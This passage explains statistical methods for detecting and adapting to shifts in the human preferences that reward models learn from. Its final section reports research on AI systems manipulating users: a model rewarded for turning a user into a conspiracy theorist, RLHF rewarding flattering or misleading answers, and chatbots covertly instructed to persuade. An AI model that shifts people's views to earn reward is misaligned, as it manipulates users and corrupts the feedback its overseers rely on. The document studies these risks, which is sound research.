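The size of the break matters much more. A rise from 38% to 42% is about a sixth as large, but takes about 4,100 comparisons to detect, roughly 36 times as many. The developer would also need a different score, because the one above would fall by an average of 0.08 per comparison at a 42% private share and hardly ever reach the threshold. Since nobody knows the size of a break in advance, developers can combine several scores designed for breaks of different sizes, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes.

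These figures all depend on the comparisons being independent. If each labeller answers 20 similar questions, 113 comparisons come from only about six people, and the developer should wait for more comparisons.

### Comparing new losses with old ones

CUSUM needs a guess about what will change. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, only ask whether a model has become less accurate than its past performance led the forecaster to expect. They define the surprise loss as the loss on a new observation minus the average loss on the data used to fit the model. Their test statistic is

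$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n} \times \text{average surprise loss}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

where $n$ is the number of new observations and $\hat{\sigma}$ adjusts for how much the losses vary. If the model still works, $t$ should be near zero. A value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level.

In the privacy example, the value model's average loss rises from 0.66 before the break to 0.79 after it. The surprise loss is therefore about 0.12, the same as the information per comparison in the CUSUM calculation. With 100 new comparisons and many more old ones, $t$ would be about 5. But the test is meant to be used once, so a developer who repeats it every month will again get too many false alarms.

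Models usually fit their training data better than new data, even when nothing has changed. Giacomini and Rossi correct for this with a term that grows with the number of parameters. For a reward network with billions of parameters, measuring the old loss on past comparisons held out of training would be simpler.

The test can ignore harmless changes in a model's inputs. Giacomini and Rossi simulated inflation data from US unemployment figures, keeping the relationship between the two constant. A standard break test wrongly found a break every time because unemployment itself had shifted. Their test gave false alarms at about the intended rate in large samples.

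This advantage doesn't fully carry over to the Bradley-Terry model, where the expected loss depends on which answers people compare. It is 0.69 for two answers with equal scores and 0.19 for two whose scores differ by 3. If developers start asking people to compare answers with closer scores, the average loss will go up even if nobody's preferences have changed. A developer can correct for this by subtracting the model's expected loss for each pair.

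Even a real breakdown doesn't always mean the model needs to change. If labellers become careless, the losses rise but the old scores may still be right. More generally, Rossi (2022) notes in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change.

Giacomini and Rossi also tried to predict breakdowns by checking what else changed when surprise losses were high. For forecasts of US inflation a year ahead, the losses were related to how volatile inflation had been and to how the central bank set interest rates. A developer could similarly check whether a value model's losses are higher in places where more people have adopted a new technology.

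### Monitors that are always valid

CUSUM will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Some newer monitors limit the chance of *ever* giving one, however often the developer looks. They do this by treating a test as a series of bets.

The developer can imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that preferences have changed, at odds that are fair if they haven't. In the privacy example, the gambler's money could be multiplied by 1.65 after each private choice and by 0.61 after each convenient one. On average, this leaves the money unchanged as long as 38% of choices are private. A theorem called Ville's inequality states that a gambler who starts with $1 and makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. Statisticians call the gambler's fortune a test martingale.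 They call a payoff an e-value if it averages at most 1 when nothing has changed.

The weakness of this method is that the gambler usually loses money while there is no break. The average stays at $1 only because of rare, very large wins. If a break comes after 1,000 comparisons, the gambler would typically need about 1,000 more just to get back to $1, and another 24 to reach $20.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the dollar among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different starting time. One of them will start just after the break, with no losses to recover. Later gamblers get smaller shares, which lengthens the delay, but the shares shrink slowly. If the gamblers already knew the right bet, the delay in the privacy example would be about 115 comparisons after 1,000 quiet ones, and only about 183 after a million.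 They prove that some growth in the delay is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, instead give every new gambler a fresh dollar. This avoids the growing delay but, like CUSUM, only controls the average time between false alarms.

In practice the monitor has to learn the right bet as it goes. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, an earlier betting monitor had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 observations. When the shift came after 4,000 observations, the new monitor detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, while the earlier one needed 245. Liu and his co-authors also monitored an image classifier's uncertainty as photographs became blurred or otherwise corrupted. After 8,000 clean images, the median delay was 51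 images for the new monitor and 245 for the earlier one.

Both monitors compare new data with a fixed set of old data. Some others keep adding new observations to the comparison set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) warns that this can hide a change, because observations from after the break make later ones look normal. A developer who constantly updates the baseline for a value model could miss a break for the same reason.

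### What to track

So far, every comparison has been between a private option and a convenient one. Suppose instead that only 1% of comparisons are of this kind and that the break doesn't affect the rest.

If the developer tracks the affected comparisons separately, detection still takes about 113 of them, or about 11,300 comparisons in all. If the developer pools all comparisons into one percentage, the break moves that percentage by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If the other comparisons are split evenly, each comparison then provides about 0.000012 nats of evidence, and the same formula gives a delay of over a million comparisons. The formula is too cautious for such a small shift, but even with both thresholds set exactly, the delay would be about 150,000 comparisons with pooling and about 8,800 without it.

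What the developer tracks therefore matters more than which test they use. In this example, choosing between CUSUM and the divided dollar changes the delay by a factor of about two at most, while pooling can multiply the delay by 17 or more.

Developers won't know beforehand which 1% of comparisons to watch, but watching every kind separately makes the delay only about 50% longer. Suppose they divide the comparisons into 100 equally common kinds and run a separate CUSUM for each, with the threshold at 13.8. Each CUSUM gives a false alarm at most once per million comparisons of its own kind, or once per 100 million comparisons overall, so all 100 together give at most about one per million. The delay is then 11,300 comparisons. If the developers had known which kind to watch, they could have used a lower threshold for the same overall false alarm rate, and the delay would have been 7,500 comparisons.

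The categories have to match the break, so dividing comparisons by language would not help if privacy questions were equally common in every language. Within the right category, the developer also has to record which option is more private, because the share of people choosing the first option stays at 50%, as noted earlier.

### Which signals to watch

Fresh human labels are the most direct evidence of a break. The developer regularly asks people to compare options and checks their choices against the value model's predictions. The main drawback is cost, because finding a small break can take many labels. A team that collects 10,000 comparisons a month would need a little over a month to find the break in the 1% example, while one that collects 100 a month would need more than nine years. A team with few labels could focus its questions on the subjects that a new technology is most likely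 to affect.

A mismatch between labels and predictions doesn't prove that values have changed. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* reports simulations in which forecasts got worse when inputs that had no effect on the outcome shifted, because the models had mistakenly given those inputs small nonzero weights. A reward model that has wrongly learned to score long answers higher could likewise become less accurate when answers get longer.

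Each time a user overrides an assistant, by rejecting a suggestion or undoing an action, the developer gets a little evidence without paying for a label. Many people accept suggestions they don't like, which weakens the signal. Suppose an assistant always suggests the convenient option, and only a quarter of the people who would prefer the private one override it. The break then raises the override rate from 9% to 16%, and detecting it takes about 740 suggestions instead of 113 labels. A popular assistant could make that many suggestions in minutes. But moving the undo button could also change the override rate, so a developer needs to record every change to the interface.

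Overrides also only give evidence about what the assistant suggests. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) studies algorithms that learn which option people like best from pairwise choices. An algorithm that always offers its current favourites can miss a change in how people feel about the other options. One of the paper's algorithms therefore spends a fixed share of its time cycling through every pair. It compares the latest results for each pair with slightly older ones, and restarts its learning if they differ too much. A real assistant that did this would sometimes have to suggest an option that its value model considers worse, which would make it less helpful to users.

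Inputs, such as the questions people ask, are available immediately and don't require labels. But they can change without any change in values, for instance if a data leak leads more people to ask about privacy. People may also keep asking the same questions while coming to prefer different answers.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses separate monitors for the inputs and for the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If only the second gives an alarm, they conclude that the relationship has changed. In a test on American medical spending data, their method detected such a change after an average of 116 observations, compared with 537 for a method that tracked prediction failures directly. It also adapted to a harmless change in the inputs that set off unnecessary alarms in standard monitors.

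If both monitors raise alarms, however, Prinster and his co-authors attribute the problem to inputs too unlike the old ones for the model to handle. A technological transition could easily set off both, and a developer following their rule would then attribute the alarms to the new options and miss the change in values. To detect that change, the developer would need to ask people about familiar options as well as new ones.

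### Why AI labels can't reveal the break

Suppose the labels come from an AI judge that learned from people's choices before the break, when 38% of them chose the private option. If it imitates them accurately, it will still choose the private option 38% of the time after the break, because its choices depend on its training and the question, and neither has changed. Each AI label therefore carries zero nats of information about the break, so no test can detect the break from these labels, however many the developer collects.

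The value model will also seem to be working well. It learned from the same period as the judge, so the two will agree as often as before.

Mixing AI labels with human ones makes a break harder to detect. If 10% of the labels come from people and the developer tracks those separately, detecting the privacy break takes about 1,130 labels in total. If the developer pools them with the AI labels, it takes about 11,000. Labellers who secretly use a chatbot have the same effect, and the developer can't track their labels separately.

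An AI judge could reveal some of the change if it had newer training data or could read recent news and surveys. But its labels would reflect the break only as far as people had already written about it, so a change in priorities that few people had written about could still go unnoticed. An old judge is useful as a fixed record of past preferences, which the developer can compare with new human labels.

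## How can a value model be updated after a break?

Suppose the share of people choosing the private option rises from 38% to 62%, and a monitor detects the change 113 comparisons later. The developer now has about 113 comparisons from after the change and perhaps a million from before it. Refitting the model to the new comparisons alone would make its estimate imprecise, because the estimate would depend on the chance choices of a few people. If the developer used all the data instead, the estimate would be precise but still about 38%. Statisticians call the first problem variance and the second bias, and updating methods differ mostly in how much of one they accept to reduce the other.

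### Correcting a model without refitting it

Economic forecasters often correct the old model's forecasts instead of refitting the model. The simplest method, intercept correction, adds a recent forecast error to the next forecast to put it "back on track" (*Seeing into the Future*).

In the earlier example, where the series mean fell from 50 to about 17, the model first predicted 50 and the outcome was 30, an error of −20. Its next prediction was 34. Adding the −20 lowered that to 14, and the outcome was 22. The corrected forecasts were off by 8, then about 3, then about 1. Without the correction, they were off by 12, then 9, and the error stayed at nearly 7 or more.

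Differencing gives the same forecasts by another route. The forecaster uses the model to predict the change since the last observation instead of the level:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = x_t + \rho\,(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

The long-run mean $\theta$ has dropped out of the formula, so the forecaster's outdated estimate of it no longer matters.

The drawback is that the latest error is partly noise, which the correction carries into the next forecast. Take a model that always predicts the old mean. If the mean has shifted by $\delta$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error is

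$$\delta^2 + \sigma^2 \;\text{ without the correction,} \qquad 2\sigma^2 \;\text{ with it}$$

The correction therefore helps only if the shift is larger than the noise. If there was no shift, it makes the typical error 41% larger. Averaging the last few errors reduces this increase but slows recovery after a shift.

Castle and colleagues compare these devices to insurance. In their forecasts of British growth during the 2008 recession, differencing the vector autoregression cut its typical error from 2.04 percentage points to 1.14, without changing any of its estimated parameters. But when they corrected their best model of unemployment, which had no location shift, its typical error rose from 0.79 points to 1.13.

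Intercept correction in its simplest form doesn't work for a value model, because adding a constant to every score leaves a Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged. The developer would have to add the constant to only one kind of option. In the privacy example, the private option's score relative to the convenient one rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so adding 1 to the score of every private option would fix the prediction for this pair.

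That correction wouldn't fix the predictions for other pairs. Suppose another pair differs by three units of convenience and three of privacy loss. The break raises the private option's relative score from −1.5 to 1.5, so 82% of people now choose it. The corrected model gives it a relative score of −0.5 and predicts 38%. The developer needs to correct the weight on privacy, because that is what changed.

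Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, describe a similar mistake with British GDP during the pandemic. A simple autoregression fitted 2019 and 2020 very badly but forecast the next 18 months well. Adding steps and one-month blips for the lockdowns made the model fit the past closely but forecast far worse. This may be because the lockdowns changed how GDP responded to its own previous value, while the steps could only change its level. A model that includes a break in the wrong form can forecast worse than one that ignores the break.

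No one seems to have tried intercept correction on a reward model, but *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* does something close to it with real, dated judgements. Visitors to Arena can vote that both answers are bad. In 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed, the share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The researchers used votes on other models to estimate how harsh voters were each month, then subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model they were studying. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

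So a developer could keep a fixed set of old answers, ask people to judge them again every month, and use the results to adjust the other judgements. This test involved drift rather than a break, and the researchers made the correction afterwards. It also covered only absolute verdicts. The share of decisive votes won by the stronger model showed no trend in 2024, so a Bradley-Terry model of people's preferences between AI models would have needed little correction.

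### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that when refitting a model after a break, it is often better to keep some data from before the break than to discard it all. The old data can reduce the variance by more than it increases the squared bias. They find that keeping more of it helps when the break is small, when there is little data from after the break, or when the data became noisier at the break.

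The same reasoning works for a percentage. Suppose the developer has $n$ comparisons from after the break and adds $m$ from before it. If the break moved the share by $\Delta$, and a single choice has variance $v$ (about 0.24 here), the expected squared error of the pooled share is

$$\left(\frac{m\,\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{v}{n+m}$$

This is smallest when old comparisons make up a fraction $v/(2\Delta^2 n)$ of the total or, if that fraction exceeds 1, when the developer keeps them all.

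If a break moves the share from 38% to 62% and a developer has 100 new comparisons, the best number of old comparisons to keep is two. If the share rises only to 42%, the best number is 300, which reduces the typical error from 4.9 points to 3.9. Keeping 1,000 would do almost as well, so a developer with this few new comparisons could ignore a break this small and lose very little accuracy.

The formula requires the size and date of the break, which are usually uncertain. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a method that estimated the best amount of old data did slightly worse than discarding all data from before the estimated break. Small breaks were especially hard to date. When a small break came 25 observations into a series of 100, the procedures that estimated its date used 87 observations on average, although only 75 came after the break.

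Two of their methods do not require dating the break. Cross-validation fits the model to windows of different lengths and keeps the window that best predicts the most recent quarter of the data. Pooling averages the forecasts from all the windows. These methods tended to do best when breaks were small, while dating the break usually helped when it was large. When there was no break, the two methods increased the squared error by only two or three percent. The simulations used a simple economic model with 100 or 200 observations, so the percentages may not apply to value models.

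A developer could easily copy both methods by training separate reward models on the last month of labels, the last year of labels and all available labels. To cross-validate, the developer would hold the newest labels out of training and keep the model that best predicted them. To pool, the developer would average the models' predictions. But if a break came in the middle of the held-out labels, cross-validation could still pick a model that suited the old preferences.

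### Weighting labels by age

Instead of choosing a cut-off, a developer can give each comparison slightly less weight than the next one. If $\gamma$ is a number just below 1, a comparison that is $k$ comparisons old gets a weight of $\gamma^k$. In the privacy example, the weighted share's bias $n$ comparisons after the break, and its standard error, are

$$\text{bias} = 24.5 \times \gamma^n \text{ points}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}}$$

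where $p$ is the share choosing the private option. The table compares this method with simple windows, in percentage points:

| Method | Standard error | Bias 100 comparisons after the break | Bias 500 comparisons after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 comparisons | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Last 1,000 comparisons | 1.5 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| Weights with $\gamma = 0.99$ | 3.4 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Weights with $\gamma = 0.999$ | 1.1 | 22.2 | 14.9 |
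| Average of windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 11.8 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate recovers quickly after a break, but its standard error is 3.4 points while preferences are stable. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the estimate is three times as precise in stable periods, but it takes about 2,000 comparisons after the break to become the more accurate of the two. If breaks are many thousands of comparisons apart, the higher value may be better on average, though the estimate would be badly wrong for a while after each break.

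A monitor can avoid some of this trade-off. The developer can use $\gamma = 0.999$ until the alarm sounds, then restart the estimate using only the comparisons made since the CUSUM score last left zero. After 113 comparisons, the standard error would be about 4.6 points. The new estimate would probably exaggerate the change slightly, because the alarm is most likely to sound when chance has also favoured the private option.

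Son and colleagues apply weighting by age to the training of language models. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimization, multiplies the usual loss on each comparison by a weight:

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i)\big)$$

$t_i$ is the time step in which someone made comparison $i$, and $T$ is the present. The scores $r$ come from the language model itself, as in ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO). As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

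Under certain assumptions, the loss from using outdated preferences provably shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Standard guarantees for stable preferences shrink as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the guaranteed upper limit on the loss takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. The proof also requires the developer to know an upper limit on the total change in preferences, and to choose a lower $\gamma$ when that limit is higher.

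### Experiments with simulated switches

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023. In one experiment, they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps. One reward model, PairRM, chose the preferred answer in each pair up to a certain step, and another, ArmoRM, chose it from then on. The researchers varied when the switch happened and the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed. They measured how often the trained model agreed with ArmoRM on 500 new comparisons.

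When the reward models disagreed on most comparisons and the switch came late, ordinary training learned the old preferences, and weighting the data by age improved accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points. The two methods did about equally well when the models disagreed on no more than 70% of comparisons. They also did about equally well in a test with no switch, so weighting by age lost almost no accuracy there.

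The latest switch came at step 81, so only 20% of the comparisons reflected the new preferences. The researchers used $\gamma = 0.95$, which gives those comparisons about 65% of the total weight and may be why the method could learn a complete reversal. By the same calculation, the old comparisons would still have had most of the weight if the switch had come in the last 13 steps. The researchers also emphasise that their method's accuracy stayed above 50%, but guessing would achieve 50% because each test has only two answers.

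In a second experiment, the preferences switched from the more helpful answer to the safer one. Weighting by age again did better, and the advantage grew as the switch came closer to the present. But the researchers calculated $\gamma$ from the date of the switch, so a developer who doesn't know the date couldn't do the same. For a switch 20 steps before the end, their formula gives $\gamma = 0.77$, which reduces the weight of every earlier comparison to less than 1%.

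They also tested gradual change, in one test by blending survey answers from the United States step by step into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. Weighting by age gave accuracies above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could work out the trend, hardly helped.

The preference changes in all of these experiments were simulated. The results show that the method can follow such changes, but not that real preferences change in this way or that a developer could choose a good $\gamma$ in advance.

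### Updating with real dated labels

There is less evidence from real judgements. The kidney study's data are suitable for testing how to weight old and new choices, because the same people made choices in several sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that giving recent choices more weight could suit real changes of preference, while methods designed for noisy labels would suit random ones. The three methods whose accuracy they report don't discount old answers, so the results don't show whether discounting them would have stopped the errors from growing.

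Another approach avoids retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes showing a model a few recent choices and having it infer current preferences from them. The method also uses how long each person took to choose, since a quick choice often indicates a strong preference. In experiments on simulated and real decisions, this made the model more robust to changed preferences. But estimates from so few choices can be imprecise. With only 20 choices and no response times, the standard error in the privacy example would be about 11 points.

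Whichever method a developer uses, retraining on new labels can damage what the model had already learned correctly. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, describes adding a penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour. The penalty helps if the break affected only a few preferences, but it also makes the changed ones harder to learn. Choosing the penalty's strength is much like choosing $\gamma$.

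Discounting only the outdated labels would probably be better. In the earlier example, the break affected only the 1% of comparisons that involved privacy, so discarding every old label would throw away the 99% that are still good. A developer who monitors each kind of comparison separately could lower $\gamma$ only for the kind that set off the alarm.

### Changes that no algorithm can follow

So far, this section has assumed that preferences stay stable long enough after a break to be worth learning. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) study what happens when they don't. In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly offers two options and observes which one wins. Its regret in each round is the current best option's average chance of beating the two offered options, minus 50%. A good algorithm's total regret grows more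 slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round approaches zero.

Their counterexample has three options. Before every round, a coin toss decides which of two sets of preferences applies:

| Comparison | Chance that the first option wins, if heads | Chance that the first option wins, if tails |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | just over 50% | just under 50% |
| B against C | just over 50% | just under 50% |
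| A against C | 100% | 0% |

B is always a safe choice because it is never much worse than the best option, while A and C are each disastrous half the time. But the algorithm doesn't observe the coin, and over many rounds each option in every pair wins exactly 50% of the comparisons, so the algorithm can't identify B as the safe option. Always choosing B doesn't solve the problem, because in an equally possible case A is the safe option and the comparisons look the same. Suk and Agarwal prove that for any algorithm, in at least one such case, the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least $T/8$. That is 12,500 after 100,000 rounds, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the average regret per round.

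They show that an algorithm can avoid this trap if preferences satisfy two conditions in every round. Write $\delta(i,k)$ for how far the chance that $i$ beats $k$ exceeds 50%. For any three options ranked $i$, $j$, $k$ from best to worst:

$$\delta(i,k) \ge \max\{\delta(i,j),\,\delta(j,k)\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta(i,k) \le \delta(i,j) + \delta(j,k)$$

The first is called strong stochastic transitivity and the second the stochastic triangle inequality. The counterexample violates the second because, when the coin lands heads, A is barely better than B and B is barely better than C, yet A always beats C. If the inequality held, A could be only slightly better than C, and choosing the wrong option would do little harm.

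Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy both conditions. The first holds because a larger gap in scores always gives a larger advantage. The second holds because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so the advantages from two smaller gaps add up to at least the advantage from the combined gap. For example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, each option's chance of beating the next is 23 percentage points above even. The first option's chance of beating the last is 38 points above even, which is more than 23 but less than the sum, 46.

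Under these conditions, the total regret of Suk and Agarwal's algorithm is at most about $\sqrt{K(L+1)T}$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. $K$ is the number of options, $T$ is the number of rounds, and $L$ is the number of changes serious enough that no option remained safe throughout. The algorithm doesn't need $L$ as an input. If $K$ and $L$ stay the same, 100 times as many rounds raise this bound only about tenfold.

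People's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, even if a value model uses it. Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Across the population, A beats B 60% of the time, B always beats C, and A beats C 60% of the time. Measured from an even split, A's advantage over C is only 10 points, while B's is 50. This breaks the first condition, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

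The impossibility result does not apply when breaks are rare, even without the two conditions. In the counterexample, preferences change in about half of all rounds, so the number of changes grows with the number of comparisons. Suk and Agarwal point out that earlier guarantees still hold when changes are few. After a technological transition, people would probably make millions of comparisons before the next break, which would give a value model plenty of time to learn their new preferences.

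The counterexample better describes an assistant that serves two groups with opposite tastes without knowing which group each user belongs to. Together, the groups could choose each option half the time even if nobody ever changed their mind. In this case the developer needs a record of who made each choice, not a faster way of updating.

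## Should an AI system follow every change in preferences?

When a developer refits a value model after a break, the new preferences replace the old ones. That seems right if people changed their minds after thinking about a new technology, but less so if they changed them because an AI assistant spent a year recommending whatever was easiest to provide. A break test can't distinguish the two cases, because the labels could be identical in both.

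### When the AI can change the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a person's reward function, the formula that scores what the AI system does, can change. The score is $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the system's action, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The action can affect the next $\theta$ as well as the next situation, so a system can earn a higher score by giving people what they want or by changing what they want.

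In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. He is a conspiracy theorist at the next step if it does, and his usual self if it doesn't.

| Action | Score from usual Bob | Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Don't show them | 10 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his usual self and there are three steps. The best plan depends on which version of Bob does the scoring:

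| Whose preferences count | Total for never showing | Total for always showing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Current: Bob at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final: Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Privileged: the conspiracy theorist, whatever happens | −300 | 300 |

Under the current objective, the system loses 100 points at the first step if it changes Bob, then gains 100 at each of the next two. Over only two steps, it would score 0 by changing him and 20 by leaving him alone. Over three or more steps, it scores higher by changing him. Under the final objective, changing him scores higher even over one step, because the plan is scored using the preferences Bob has after the change.

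Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods resemble these objectives. A recommendation system that maximises clicks over time counts each click as the user makes it, which is close to the current objective. RLHF is closer to the final objective because people usually judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by flattering or misleading them. Training a chatbot over long simulated conversations against a fixed reward model would be closer to the initial objective.

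The initial objective looks safest in the table only because the developer happened to collect Bob's preferences early. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist at that point, the system would have kept him that way. Refitting the value model might not have helped, because Bob would have said again that he wanted conspiracy theories.

A system that optimises for a person's initial preferences can also be rewarded for changing that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. Such a system would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

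The other four objectives are more cautious. The system could look only one step ahead, or use the preferences the person would have developed without it. It could satisfy current preferences on condition that it doesn't alter their course. Or it could act only in ways that every version of the person likes at least as much as having no system. All four leave the usual Bob alone. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later, and under the last two objectives the system often can't do anything useful.

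A second example suggests that no formula based on the scores alone will be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. Once it gets her to exercise, she is glad, and wants it to do the same next time even if she objects. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but a rule that uses only the scores can't do both.

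The scores are invented, so the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often. Adding up the scores assumes that 100 points from one version of Bob are worth as much as 100 from the other, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is contested.

### Can AI systems change people's opinions?

AI systems can change people's political opinions, at least in conversations set up for the purpose. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 77,000 British adults in which 19 language models tried to persuade people on political issues. One version of GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up one month after an earlier round, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

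Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9. They were deliberately trying to make the chatbot more persuasive, but the result shows that a reward for changing minds can make a system better at it, as Carroll and colleagues assume in their model.

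Everyday chatbot use seems much less persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

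The covert arguments had little effect partly because the chatbots rarely had a chance to make them. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The comparison also favors the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. But if that effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did, after a month it would still be about four times as large as the effect of the covert arguments.

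This is reassuring about secret campaigns on a single policy, but less so about a preference that affects many ordinary requests, such as convenience over privacy, because an assistant could favour one side every time it recommended an app.

AI can also influence people without a conversation. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. When people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side, their attitudes moved towards that side. Telling them about the bias, before or after, didn't reduce the shift, according to *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* (Neuroscience News).

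There is less evidence about moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. When it argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later.

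However, extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, the same direction the chatbot was pushing. The comparison scenarios started at an average of about 5.5, so they wouldn't show this effect clearly. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out, but a larger study in which the chatbot pushed ratings in randomly chosen directions would be more convincing.

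### The lock-in hypothesis

If AI systems learn from people and also influence them, the two could keep reinforcing each other's views. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this could entrench beliefs so firmly that opposing evidence hardly changes them.

In their mathematical model, 100 people and one AI system try to estimate a number. Each person makes noisy observations and tells the AI system what they believe. The system combines these beliefs and announces the result, which people treat as independent evidence even though it partly repeats what they said. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the system gives each person's belief, $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the system's, and $N$ the number of participants, including the system. Evidence that goes out from the system to everyone and back again returns multiplied by

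$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this is less than 1, the repeated evidence fades and new observations eventually lead everyone to the right answer. If it is more than 1, the early evidence grows with each round and outweighs new observations, and the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen.

This threshold is less alarming than it looks. People tend to give less weight to an opinion when it comes from a larger group, so the product doesn't have to grow with the number of users. Fact-checking and AI systems that learn from sources other than their users also weaken the loop. The model is also about a number with a right answer. For human values that have no right answer, the closest equivalent would be early opinions crowding out later ones.

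Laboratory evidence supports one part of the loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Using a biased system made people's judgements more biased.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in a year of messages from about 167,000 users of a site offering access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics and religion were. On three dates when the site switched to a newer version, the trend in variety turned downwards. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

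A new version might also attract different users or questions. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six of their measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage, which seems fair. It justifies a randomised experiment but doesn't show that lock-in is happening.

### How feedback misleads a monitor

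An AI system that influences its users can hide a break. Suppose that without assistants, the share of people choosing the private option would rise from 38% to 62%. If assistants keep arguing for convenience and dissuade half of the people who would have switched, the share will rise only to 50%. A CUSUM designed for that smaller shift would need about 470 comparisons instead of 113 to detect it, and the developer would underestimate the change by half.

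An AI system's own influence can also cause a break. Suppose a new version of an assistant favours private apps and reaches every user in the same week. The share of users choosing the private option jumps, the monitor raises an alarm, and the developer refits the value model to the new choices. The next version then recommends private apps even more strongly. The labels accurately record what people chose, but the developer has mistaken the assistant's influence for independent evidence of what people want.

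Persuasion with smaller effects could go undetected. In the basic income experiment, covert persuasion moved support for a specific payment by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Detecting a rise from 38% to 39% would take about 65,000 comparisons.

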